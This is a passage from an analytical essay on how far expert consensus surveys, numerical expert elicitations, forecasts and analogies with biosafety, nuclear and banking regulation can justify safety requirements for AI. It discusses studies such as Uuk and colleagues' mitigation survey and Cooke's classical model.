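Some of the survey's statements were hard to disagree with, such as that companies should take "adequate measures" against espionage and establish "appropriate safety restrictions". Someone who thinks most existing restrictions are useless can still agree that companies should have appropriate ones. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and they call the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because others can work out the details of a popular practice later. They did not ask respondents for their reasons, so someone who strongly agreed with audits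 could have thought that audits work, that they are cheap, or that a decent company ought to submit to them.

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction and other threats to public health, and discrimination. This was a better question than the 2023 survey's, and the answers varied more. Depending on the risk, agreement ranged from 51% to 84% for filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and from 70% to 91% for reports of safety incidents. But agreement doesn't show how large a reduction the experts expected, since one who expects 2% and one who expects 60% can give the same answer.

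The two surveys also overlap, because Uuk and colleagues drew partly on the 2023 survey when choosing their measures. Their criteria included whether experts had already recommended a measure for similar risks and whether there was evidence that it had worked in a related field. They cite the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of their 27 measures. Whistleblower protection, for example, was not among the 2023 survey's original 50 statements. One respondent suggested it, Uuk and colleagues cited that suggestion as one of two sources when they added the measure to their list, and after their own survey they named it as one of eight priorities. It may well deserve its place, but anyone who treats the two surveys as independent support for the same measures is counting some of that support twice.

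Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that each measure was legally required, that companies implemented it well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it, so that the ratings would reflect the measure's value apart from enforcement problems. Respondents were therefore assuming 100% compliance and judging only the later steps in the chain from the rule to the harm. An expert who expected companies to hire friendly auditors and give them three days with the model could still follow the instructions and strongly agree that audits would work. Several respondents objected that their ratings depended on some large "ifs", and Uuk and colleagues accept that the results may be too optimistic about how the measures would work in practice.

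A third survey shows that experts do not endorse every proposal. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collected the views of 166 people on 98 statements about thresholds. On the same scale from -2 to 2, respondents disagreed that companies alone should set thresholds (-1.43) and that there should be a single threshold based on computing power (-0.53). They were divided over what role computing power should play.

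They strongly agreed that thresholds need a justification (1.42), but there was no consensus on how to justify them. Analysing how a model might cause harm had the most support as a basis for capability thresholds (1.05), while expert opinion had only moderate support as a basis for risk thresholds (0.63). They also agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for a given level of capability (1.13), and a requirement to apply particular safeguards at a particular level depends on knowing this.

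### How far an endorsement should move anyone

Suppose that half of 1,000 proposed controls work, and that expert panels endorse 95% of the controls that work and 90% of those that do not. The panels endorse 475 working controls and 450 useless ones. About 51% of the 925 endorsed controls work, barely more than the 50% among all 1,000.

Now suppose someone tests all 1,000 controls, and 80% of those that work pass, as do 10% of those that do not. That means 400 working controls pass, along with 50 that do not work, so a control that passes has an 89% chance of working. It would take 39 independent endorsements to provide as much evidence as one passed test.

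These rates are invented, and we can't get the real ones from the consensus studies, because nobody in them knew which controls worked. But we know roughly what share of statements the panels passed, and that limits what an endorsement can show. In the first round of Health CARE-AI, 95% passed. If a panel passes 950 of the 1,000 controls and 500 of the 1,000 work, then at most 500 of those 950 can work, or 53%, even if the panel never rejects a good control.

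The starting point of 50% may be too low, because a literature review or a working group may have removed the worst ideas before the vote. Perhaps 80% of the controls on a typical list work, which would also explain why so many pass. In that case, the confidence comes from the screening, and the vote adds very little. At the same rates, endorsement would raise someone's confidence that a control works from 80% to 81%.

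We would then have to ask how good the screening was. Much of the screening in FUTURE-AI involved merging overlapping recommendations and removing overly specific ones. Uuk and colleagues refined an initial list of 37 measures with the help of ratings from 15 workshop participants, so part of their screening was itself a small opinion survey.

### What weakens an endorsement

We learn little about any one item from a panel that passes nearly everything. Raising the agreement threshold makes a panel selective only if its members are willing to vote against items. *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* (Seringa, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2026) required 80% agreement instead of the 70% in Health CARE-AI, and 55 recommendations still passed. Its panel had 27 members, four of whom joined only for the second round.

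Asking people how important a control is, instead of what effect it has, is a different weakness that more careful voting would not fix. Müller, Patel and colleagues (2026) polled 914 people around the world for *Seven deadly sins in artificial intelligence for digital medicine*. Of these, 85% fully agreed that blind trust in AI can lead to harmful decisions, and 81% agreed, fully or partly, that overregulation can hold back innovation. A supporter of compulsory clinician review could cite the first figure and an opponent the second, but neither figure is evidence of whether review catches errors.

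Müller and colleagues gave respondents seven ready-made statements, and they rightly say that agreement with these does not show that people would have raised the same concerns on their own. A few respondents complained that the wording was leading. The results are also open to odd interpretations. Müller and colleagues conclude that countries with advanced AI industries were the most vocal in demanding tighter regulation, even though people in those countries were more likely to see overregulation as a danger.

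People who disagree can endorse the same statement if its wording is vague. In the thresholds survey, the statement that thresholds should be "future-proof" was among the most popular (1.47). Schuett and colleagues later noted that the phrase could mean either that thresholds should withstand technological change or that regulators should update them often. A company that wanted a fixed rule and a regulator that wanted to revise it every year could both have endorsed the statement.

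Respondents may also share a stake in the answer. In the thresholds survey, private-sector respondents were slightly against using computing power to select models for further scrutiny (-0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model passes a capability threshold (0.5, compared with 1.33 for the others). Respondents as a whole recognised the problem, giving the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set the second-highest score of all 98.

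The 2023 survey is harder to interpret. Staff of AI companies supported the 50 practices more than academics did (1.54 against 1.16 on average), and they may know better what works. But Schuett and colleagues based some of the statements on things the companies already did or planned to do, so the staff were partly endorsing their own employers' practices and plans.

Dropouts and refusals can skew a panel in the same way. Of the 303 people Uuk and colleagues approached, 17% worked in industry, but only 8% of those who answered did. Another 29 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and the results exclude their partial answers. Some of them may have been busy, since the survey was long and took place in August. But if they found the questions unanswerable, the percentages leave out that judgment.

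Endorsement is also weaker evidence when the people giving it don't have to consider trade-offs. A member of the FUTURE-AI consortium could approve all 30 practices without deciding what a hospital should give up to pay for them. Uuk and colleagues warn that experts who agree that a measure would reduce risk may not support adopting it, because the survey did not fully consider costs. Yet in the same paper they use the ratings to recommend that regulators make independent audits and incident reporting compulsory.

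Finally, experts need feedback to learn which of their opinions are wrong. Doctors see what happens to their patients, yet even they can agree on a harmful treatment until a trial shows the harm, as happened with the drugs for irregular heartbeats. Experts on frontier AI get much less feedback. Someone who recommended outside audits in 2023 has probably never seen a comparison between the harm caused by audited and unaudited models, so after three more years they may be more confident but no more accurate.

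### What makes an endorsement stronger

The simplest improvement is to make people choose between measures. Besides collecting ratings, Uuk and colleagues asked each expert to pick the ten measures, out of 27, that would together reduce risk the most. Nearly two-thirds included outside audits before release. If everyone picks ten, the average measure appears on 37% of the lists, so two-thirds is a clear preference. But Uuk and colleagues also singled out eight priorities partly because more than 40% of experts had picked them, and that threshold is barely above the average.

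Asking respondents to choose their top measures also reveals differences that ratings don't show. In 2023, no respondents disagreed that companies should check customers' identities before letting them use powerful models. A year later, 9% of Uuk and colleagues' respondents said this was not yet technically feasible, the highest figure for any measure, and relatively few put it in their top ten.

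A forced choice can therefore have a much better likelihood ratio than a rating. Suppose that a measure appears on most experts' lists 50% of the time if it works and 25% of the time if it doesn't. The ratio is 2, so someone who thought the measure had a 50% chance of working should raise that to 67%. A good test would raise it further, while an easy vote would raise it only to 51%. A ranking still can't show that the top measure works, because some measure will rank first even if none of them work.

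Another improvement is to ask people who have experienced the outcomes. For *Patient- and Caregiver-Informed Considerations*, Desai, Dobes and colleagues (2026) held discussions with 16 advocates for patients and caregivers, including cancer survivors and relatives of people with dementia. Nine of the advocates rated seven considerations for AI tools in medical decisions, then ranked them by importance so they couldn't call everything essential. They discussed the results as a group before a final ranking.

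Some participants had lived through years of misdiagnosis. They described a failure that outsiders can easily miss, in which an AI tool collects a patient's history, the clinician never reads it, and the patient has to go through everything again. Their account gives researchers a specific failure to count and a reason to doubt any estimate that assumes clinicians read what the tool gives them, though it doesn't show how often the failure happens. The participants were also comfortable with AI support as long as humans oversaw it, which is evidence of what patients would accept but not of how well the overseers would perform.

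Endorsements are also more useful when the organisers record dissent and the reasons for it. Sonnenberg and colleagues collected many comments but did not systematically analyse where groups disagreed. Uuk and colleagues gathered about 120 pages of explanations, which are in some ways more valuable than their percentages. Supporters of audits worried that model evaluation had no standard methods and that auditors might lack independence or expertise. Supporters of risk assessments before release worried that companies assessing their own models would be biased towards release. Each worry identifies a step where a popular control could fail, which someone could check. Organisers can also ask for numbers instead of agreement, as a Delphi study with 272 experts did. This at least lets readers see whether two people who "strongly agree" expect the same thing.

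### What endorsement is good for

Consensus studies are less useful for showing that a control works than for showing whether a requirement is clear, feasible and acceptable to the people who must follow it. A requirement needs all three qualities, and panel members often have direct knowledge of them. Clarity matters because a rule that readers interpret differently will not have a consistent effect, even if the idea behind it is good. When the FUTURE-AI organisers brought in outside experts, they found that most of the remaining disagreement came from unclear or misunderstood wording, which they could then correct. They also changed "diverse, heterogeneous data" to "representative data" because many members found the first phrase ambiguous.

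The panel's doubts about compulsory third-party evaluation are useful for the same reason. People who work in hospitals with few resources know better than most whether they could find and pay an outside evaluator. If they say they could not, a regulator should expect low compliance. Surveys can also show where companies are likely to resist. In a 2023 survey, company staff gave an average score of 0.5 to notifying a government before deploying a powerful model, while academics gave it 1.5. The groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but it suggests where a voluntary commitment might not be enough.

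For questions of value, agreement may be close to the right kind of evidence. Some participants in Health CARE-AI doubted whether the framework needed a principle on building fairness into the design of AI systems when another already told users to watch for bias. The panel kept both because it did not want fairness to depend only on users' vigilance. That decision is partly a judgement about who should be responsible for preventing bias, which an experiment could not settle even if it showed which arrangement produces less bias. Much of the framework involves similar judgements because it sets standards of professional conduct, and a profession's own agreement carries some authority on those. It carries less when the people affected are mostly absent, and Sonnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that patients and caregivers were less well represented than other groups.

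Sometimes endorsement is the only evidence available. Sonnenberg and colleagues chose a Delphi study because there were no definitive empirical standards. Uuk and colleagues published their survey of 76 experts on 27 measures in November 2024, when European officials had to produce guidance for AI companies by the following May. Nobody could have run trials of all 27 measures in six months, and some of the risks had caused no harm that could be counted. An official in that position would do better to consult the experts than to pick measures at random, particularly if the experts had to choose among the measures and give reasons.

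The same rankings can help decide what to test first. If two-thirds of experts would put outside audits among their ten best measures, and governments are likely to spend money on audits as a result, it is worth finding out early whether audits change what companies do. Uuk and colleagues also suggest this kind of future research, calling for data on incident rates, costs and safety outcomes.

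## When do experts' numerical estimates deserve weight?

If an expert rates a control 5 out of 5 for importance, no later event can prove the rating wrong. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate areas of technical safety research. The top-ranked area got 5.00 for importance from three raters, but nothing that happened later could show that it deserved a 3.

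A numerical estimate can be tested against what happens. Suppose an expert says that clinician review will catch 60% of an AI system's wrong diagnoses, and is 90% sure that the figure lies between 45% and 75%. A trial can show whether it does. One trial is weak evidence of the expert's skill, since even a good forecaster should miss one such range in ten. After 20 or 30 estimates, though, anyone can check the expert's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Unlike a rating of 4.6, an estimate can also be used to calculate how much a rule would reduce harm. But it could still be inaccurate, so it deserves weight only if the people who produced it have shown that they can estimate similar things well.

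### How a structured elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or quantities from experts. The organisers must first define the quantity. "How effective is clinician review?" is too vague to score. A better question is "Of 1,000 wrong AI diagnoses in American hospitals in 2027, how many will affect treatment if a clinician must review each one, and how many if review is not required?" *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking about things the experts might observe directly, and choosing people who know the subject rather than people trained in statistics. It also reports that almost every choice of method lacks empirical evidence, so the procedure is based partly on custom.

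SaferAI, the nonprofit that scored company frameworks, uses a procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes as a way to reduce overconfidence. Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried it on a panel of cybersecurity experts in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each expert first worked alone, answering each question with written reasons and four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the extremes. They then met online to discuss one another's figures, and each gave a second set, which the researchers combined. Working alone at the start keeps people from copying whoever speaks first, and the discussion lets them clear up misunderstandings without having to agree.

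The last step, combining the experts' answers, is easy to get wrong. It is better to average their probabilities than the ends of their ranges. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is just as narrow but very unlikely according to both experts. Averaging the probabilities allows for both experts' ranges. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of their combined probabilities was close to the true number, 200.

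Adding experts to a panel may not make its average forecast more reliable. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) reports that experts' single-number forecasts are occasionally wrong by enormous amounts. Such errors may prevent the average from ever converging, however many experts answer.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

The organisers asked about salmonella in beef because they could check the answer. The mathematician Roger Cooke has spent decades developing the classical model, a method that uses such questions to decide how much weight each expert should get. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) describes how it works. The experts answer the questions of interest, which nobody can answer from existing data, and perhaps ten calibration questions from their field, whose answers the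 organisers know or will soon learn. They give a range for each question.

The organisers then compute two scores. Statistical accuracy is, roughly, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss as often as this one did. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can avoid misses by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and in the usual version experts with very low statistical accuracy get no weight.

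For example, suppose two doctors estimate how many of 100 wrong AI diagnoses a reviewer would catch. Dr A expects 30 and Dr B expects 80. On ten calibration questions, A's 90% ranges miss the truth once and B's miss it four times. A well-calibrated expert would have a 65% chance of missing at least once, but only a 1.3% chance of missing at least four times. Even if B's narrower ranges score 2 for informativeness and A's score 1, multiplying each doctor's probability by their informativeness score gives 0.65 for A and 0.026 for B, so A gets 96% of the weight. The combined estimate is about 32, compared with 55 if both doctors counted equally.

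Weight can be just as concentrated in real panels. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated patients' risk of dying within 30 days. Only two were well calibrated on the 14 test questions, and those two got 93% of the weight. This weighting lowered the estimated risk for every case the panel considered. *Expert Elicitation*, which covers 33 applications of the method, reports that less than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. Readers should therefore be wary of any expert's stated certainty until they have seen that expert's calibration score.

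It is less clear that performance weights beat a simple average. They did better in 44 of 45 early comparisons, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out two problems with those tests. The researchers scored the results with the method's own formula, and they used the same questions that had set the weights. Colson and Cooke dealt with the second problem by setting the weights on 80% of the calibration questions and testing them on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 of 33 studies, which Cooke and colleagues later updated to 42 of 49.

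These counts still use the method's own formula, and they don't show the trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. On the held-out questions, the equally weighted panels had slightly better statistical accuracy (0.54 against 0.43), but the performance-weighted panels scored higher overall because they were more informative. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites three studies in which equal weights did about as well as performance weights or only slightly worse. In a World Health Organization project, *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, performance weights had the better combined score in 62% of cases. The simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) suggest one explanation for these mixed results. In them, simple performance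 weights clearly beat equal weights on new questions, but the optimised version, which gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts, gained little or nothing.

In another comparison, Cooke and colleagues found that averaging experts' middle estimates produced errors 65% larger than those from the best weighted method and 46% larger than those from combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement came from using the full ranges, which a survey can collect and combine without calibration questions.

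Calibration questions are also useful only to the extent that they resemble the question the experts are ultimately asked. Suitable ones are fairly easy to find in medicine, where researchers have used the classical model to estimate how well treatments work, as in *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*. For clinician review, organisers could ask about error rates in hospital studies that the experts have not yet seen. Cybersecurity has decades of incident records to draw on. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biological weapons have no comparable record, because almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated modern attack. Experts who are well calibrated about laboratory accidents could still be badly wrong about terrorists.

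### What 272 experts expect from mitigations

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to put numbers on AI risks, and it did not use calibration questions. It reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 risks, run between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk they felt qualified to judge, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to democracy or rights.

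The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic under business as usual, but only five with mitigations.

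The drop from 18 to five depends on the threshold chosen. At a threshold of 5%, the count would be 24 in both scenarios. The probabilities are a better guide, and the table shows them for four of the risks that the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
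| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The panel expected the mitigations, taken together, to remove about half of the risk. This is some support for acting, though the wording guaranteed part of the result. The scenario described the effort as cost-effective, so any expert who accepted it had to assume some benefit.

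The figures cannot justify any single control, because Saeri and colleagues did not specify which controls were in the package. They kept the description short for fear that details would anchor people's answers, and they accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. One could have been thinking of outside audits and another of liability laws. Even if everyone had imagined the same ten controls, a fall from 21% to 12% could come from just one of them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask which mitigations would work, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on that question.

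They also caution that the probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Some had nominated themselves, and volunteers may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. The estimates also can't be fully checked later. By late 2030 we will know whether a million people have died, but only one of the two scenarios can happen, so nobody can observe the difference between them.

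*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), an earlier study, asked narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, the experts' forecasts fell close to the original level when they assumed measures such as compulsory screening of DNA orders and safeguards on AI models. These forecasts are closer to what a rule-maker needs because they cover specific controls. But the annual risk is so small that we could wait decades without learning whether 0.3% or 1.5% was more accurate.

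### How experts' estimates have fared

Researchers can score forecasts much sooner if they ask about the result of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had AI models from mid-2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

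The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Virologists, who presumably knew the laboratory work best, were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were closest, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small and this was only one trial, but the typical forecaster overestimated how much difference AI would make, and a requirement depends on that kind of estimate.

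After learning the result, the experts lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. This may be reasonable, since AI models keep improving and a novice in a laboratory is only one route to an outbreak. But it means an expert can be badly wrong about one step and still give much the same figure for the final harm.

Most forecasters have made the opposite mistake about AI progress and underestimated its pace. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd's own projections for the end of 2026, published in a March 2025 article that critics accused of repeating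 company hype, also turned out to be too slow.

Some forecasts have been accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, was 40% and the result was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 points. The superforecasters were the best group at predicting the laboratory trial and among the worst at predicting AI progress, so a good record on one kind of question does not guarantee a good record on another. We also cannot correct the errors by adjusting every expert's figure in the same direction, because they made AI seem more dangerous in one case and less dangerous in the other.

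Direct experience may not be enough either. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of almost 40%.

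METR's later results, published in February 2026, suggested a speedup instead. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers had avoided submitting tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The newer figures still show that a measured effect can go out of date too, and that the 2025 slowdown is no longer a good estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed. They don't show that the developers' original belief was correct, because that belief was about older tools.

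Clinicians who are asked how many AI errors they catch are in a similar position to METR's developers. They usually don't know about the errors they miss.

### Estimating one step at a time

Researchers can break the path to harm into steps and ask experts about each one, instead of asking for the total risk. Murray and colleagues built nine such models for cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing several steps, such as getting into a network. Experts estimate the chance of completing each step assuming the previous one has succeeded.

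Nine of the 43 invited experts gave estimates for one model, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert estimated up to ten factors five times, each time assuming that attackers had an AI able to solve a harder benchmark task, for up to 50 estimates in all. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, and the disagreement grew as the tasks got harder. One expert, apparently without noticing, gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the no-AI figure on the form.

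The researchers also had an AI model play the part of five different experts. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' numbers as with the AI model's. Multiplication compounds small errors, so someone who overestimates each of ten factors by 25% gets a total more than nine times too high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

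The models also don't estimate how much a safeguard reduces risk. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around the safeguards or by using a model that anyone can download and modify, so their figures describe the hazard without any effective control. To estimate a filter's effect, someone would also need to estimate at least the share of attackers it stops and the share of those who then fail to find another way. If a filter stops 70% of attackers but half of those it stops switch to an unguarded model, attacks fall by 35%.

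Even so, the approach has an advantage over asking for one overall number, because people can see which step they disagree about and measure it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) treats expert estimates as a starting point that uplift trials and other tests should increasingly inform. Meanwhile, suitable experts are hard to find. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that very few people understand both AI and a field such as biosecurity, and they left open whether superforecasters could usefully estimate a single step in a cyberattack.

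### What an elicitation should report

A regulator who wants to base a rule on experts' numbers should be able to find the following in the report:

1. The exact question, including the outcome, the place, the period and the named control, with one estimate for the world with the control and one for the world without it. It should also state whether the experts assumed that everyone would comply.
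2. Every expert's range and reasons, before and after discussion. A median of 30% means one thing if everyone said between 25% and 35%, and another if half said 5% and half said 55%.
3. The experts' scores on questions with known answers, and an argument that those questions resemble the real one. If there were no such questions, the report should say so next to the headline figure, not in an appendix.
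4. How many people the organisers invited, who declined or dropped out, and who stands to gain from the rule.
5. The combined result under equal weights as well as any other weights. If the case for the rule depends on one or two highly weighted experts, readers should know that.
6. A result that would show the estimate to be wrong, and a date for checking it. For clinician review this could be the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch in the first six months. For rarer harms it may have to be one step on the way, such as how many testers get past a filter.

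## When does an analogy with another industry justify a requirement?

When nobody has measured a control's effect and no expert has a track record of predicting it, the control's supporters often point to another industry. They might argue, for example, that AI companies should have inspectors on site because nuclear plants do. AI researchers have borrowed widely in this way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a review of risk assessment methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and Stelling and colleagues scored company frameworks against criteria adapted from other industries.

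The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The control reduced harm in industry A.
2. AI resembles industry A in the respects that made the control work.
3. So the control will reduce harm from AI.

The first premise, that the control worked in the other industry, is a historical claim and should be checked first against evidence. A control can be old, respected and compulsory even if nobody has checked whether it works.

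The second premise needs two tests. One is whether the mechanism that makes the control work also exists for AI. A financial auditor can compare a company's books with its bank's records, but an auditor assessing whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon has no second set of records to consult. The good record of financial audits is therefore only partial evidence that AI audits would work.

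The other question is whether some difference between the industries breaks the mechanism. With AI, the differences most likely to do so are attackers who adapt, systems that change within months, and a shortage of accidents to learn from. Airport security illustrates the first. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Misuse filters also face attackers who can adapt, whereas aviation safety deals with hazards such as ice on a wing, which can't. The record of aviation security is therefore probably a better guide to misuse filters than the record of aviation safety.

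The argument has to pass all three tests, so we multiply their probabilities. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a control worked in the old industry, 60% sure that AI shares the mechanism if it did, and 50% sure that the differences leave the mechanism intact if AI shares it. The whole argument then has a 24% chance of holding. If it fails, the control might still work in AI for another reason, say with the 30% probability that this person would have given it without the analogy. Their confidence that the control will work in AI should rise from 30% to about 47%, which is a useful gain but still well below their 80% confidence that it worked in the old industry.

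### Levels borrowed from laboratories and nuclear sites

Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on the four biosafety levels in a government manual that American laboratories have used since 1984. At level 1, people handle harmless microbes on an open bench. At level 4, they handle agents such as the Ebola virus in sealed cabinets or while wearing full-body suits with their own air supply.

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed something similar in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which he announced on 17 November 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, copying the biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies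 would have six months to publish them. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models. Kelly calls these "proven tools for a new threat" but gives no accident figures for any of them.

The evidence for biosafety levels is limited. *Evidence-Based Biosafety* (Kimman, Smit and Klein, 2008), a review of how well containment works, found that many practices rest on experience and expert judgement, that data on laboratory performance are scarce and fragmented, and that nobody knows how much each measure contributes. Records of infected laboratory workers don't settle the question, because most of the infections have no identified cause. Robert Pike's 1976 analysis of 3,921 cases attributed fewer than one in five to a known accident.

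Biological containment probably offers some protection, because engineers can measure how well a safety cabinet keeps particles in, and the route from an open dish to a worker's lungs is well understood. This evidence covers the mechanism and the equipment, but nobody has compared similar laboratories with and without the system of biosafety levels. A framework that cites the levels as proven is therefore relying largely on the judgement of biosafety experts.

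Biosafety levels and AI safeguards also work in only partly the same way. Biosafety levels put physical barriers between a microbe and everyone outside the room, and an AI company does something comparable when it protects a model against theft. When the company releases the model, it deliberately gives the public access, and protection then depends on filters and monitoring, which have no close equivalent in a laboratory. Users can also learn about the filters and reword their requests to get past them, which is a deliberate kind of adaptation that a virus, though it can mutate, isn't capable of.

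People defeat laboratory controls deliberately. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though the scientist died before any trial. Containment rules are meant to prevent accidents and offer little protection against an insider with authorised access. Anthropic's level 3 security has a similar gap, because it is not required to stop sophisticated insiders.

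A system of levels also depends on assigning each hazard to the right level. In June 2014, staff at a high-containment laboratory of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent a batch of anthrax bacteria to colleagues in lower-level laboratories, thinking they had killed it. Their method might not have killed all of it, and about 75 people were potentially exposed, though none fell ill. Even perfect barriers at the first laboratory would not have prevented this. AI companies constantly face the problem of assigning the right level, because a model's abilities can grow when users give it better tools or instructions.

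Nuclear facilities are easier to classify than AI models. The Department of Energy uses three hazard categories, according to whether an accident could do significant harm beyond the site, across the site or only close by. The category depends largely on how much of each radioactive material the facility holds, which can be measured directly. No comparable measurement exists for a model's contribution to a biological attack, and Anthropic has already found its own biology threshold ambiguous.

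Even a perfect classification would show only where strong safeguards are most needed, not that the safeguards assigned to the top level work. Kelly proposes testing the levels against real incidents, which could reveal that a model rated as mild had been involved in a serious one. To learn whether the safeguards work, the agencies would also need to record which ones were in place in each case, including cases where nothing went wrong.

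The evidence for the examiners is better than the evidence for the levels. Kelly models the examiners on the officials who supervise large banks and nuclear plants, and economists have measured the effect of bank supervision. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compares banks of similar size in different Federal Reserve districts. Supervisors give extra attention to the largest banks in each district, so a bank may get more attention than a similar bank in another district. The banks that got more attention held safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less.

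That effect was measured, and the mechanism seems to apply to AI too, since an examiner with full access can see problems that a company would prefer not to report. But banks have standard measures of a bad loan and long records of how often loans fail. Examiners also need to act on what they see. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems.

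### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and it later spread to offshore oil, railways and military aircraft. An engineer starts with a claim such as "the reactor will shut down safely if it loses power", breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. Since 2024, researchers have drafted similar arguments for frontier AI, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their frameworks.

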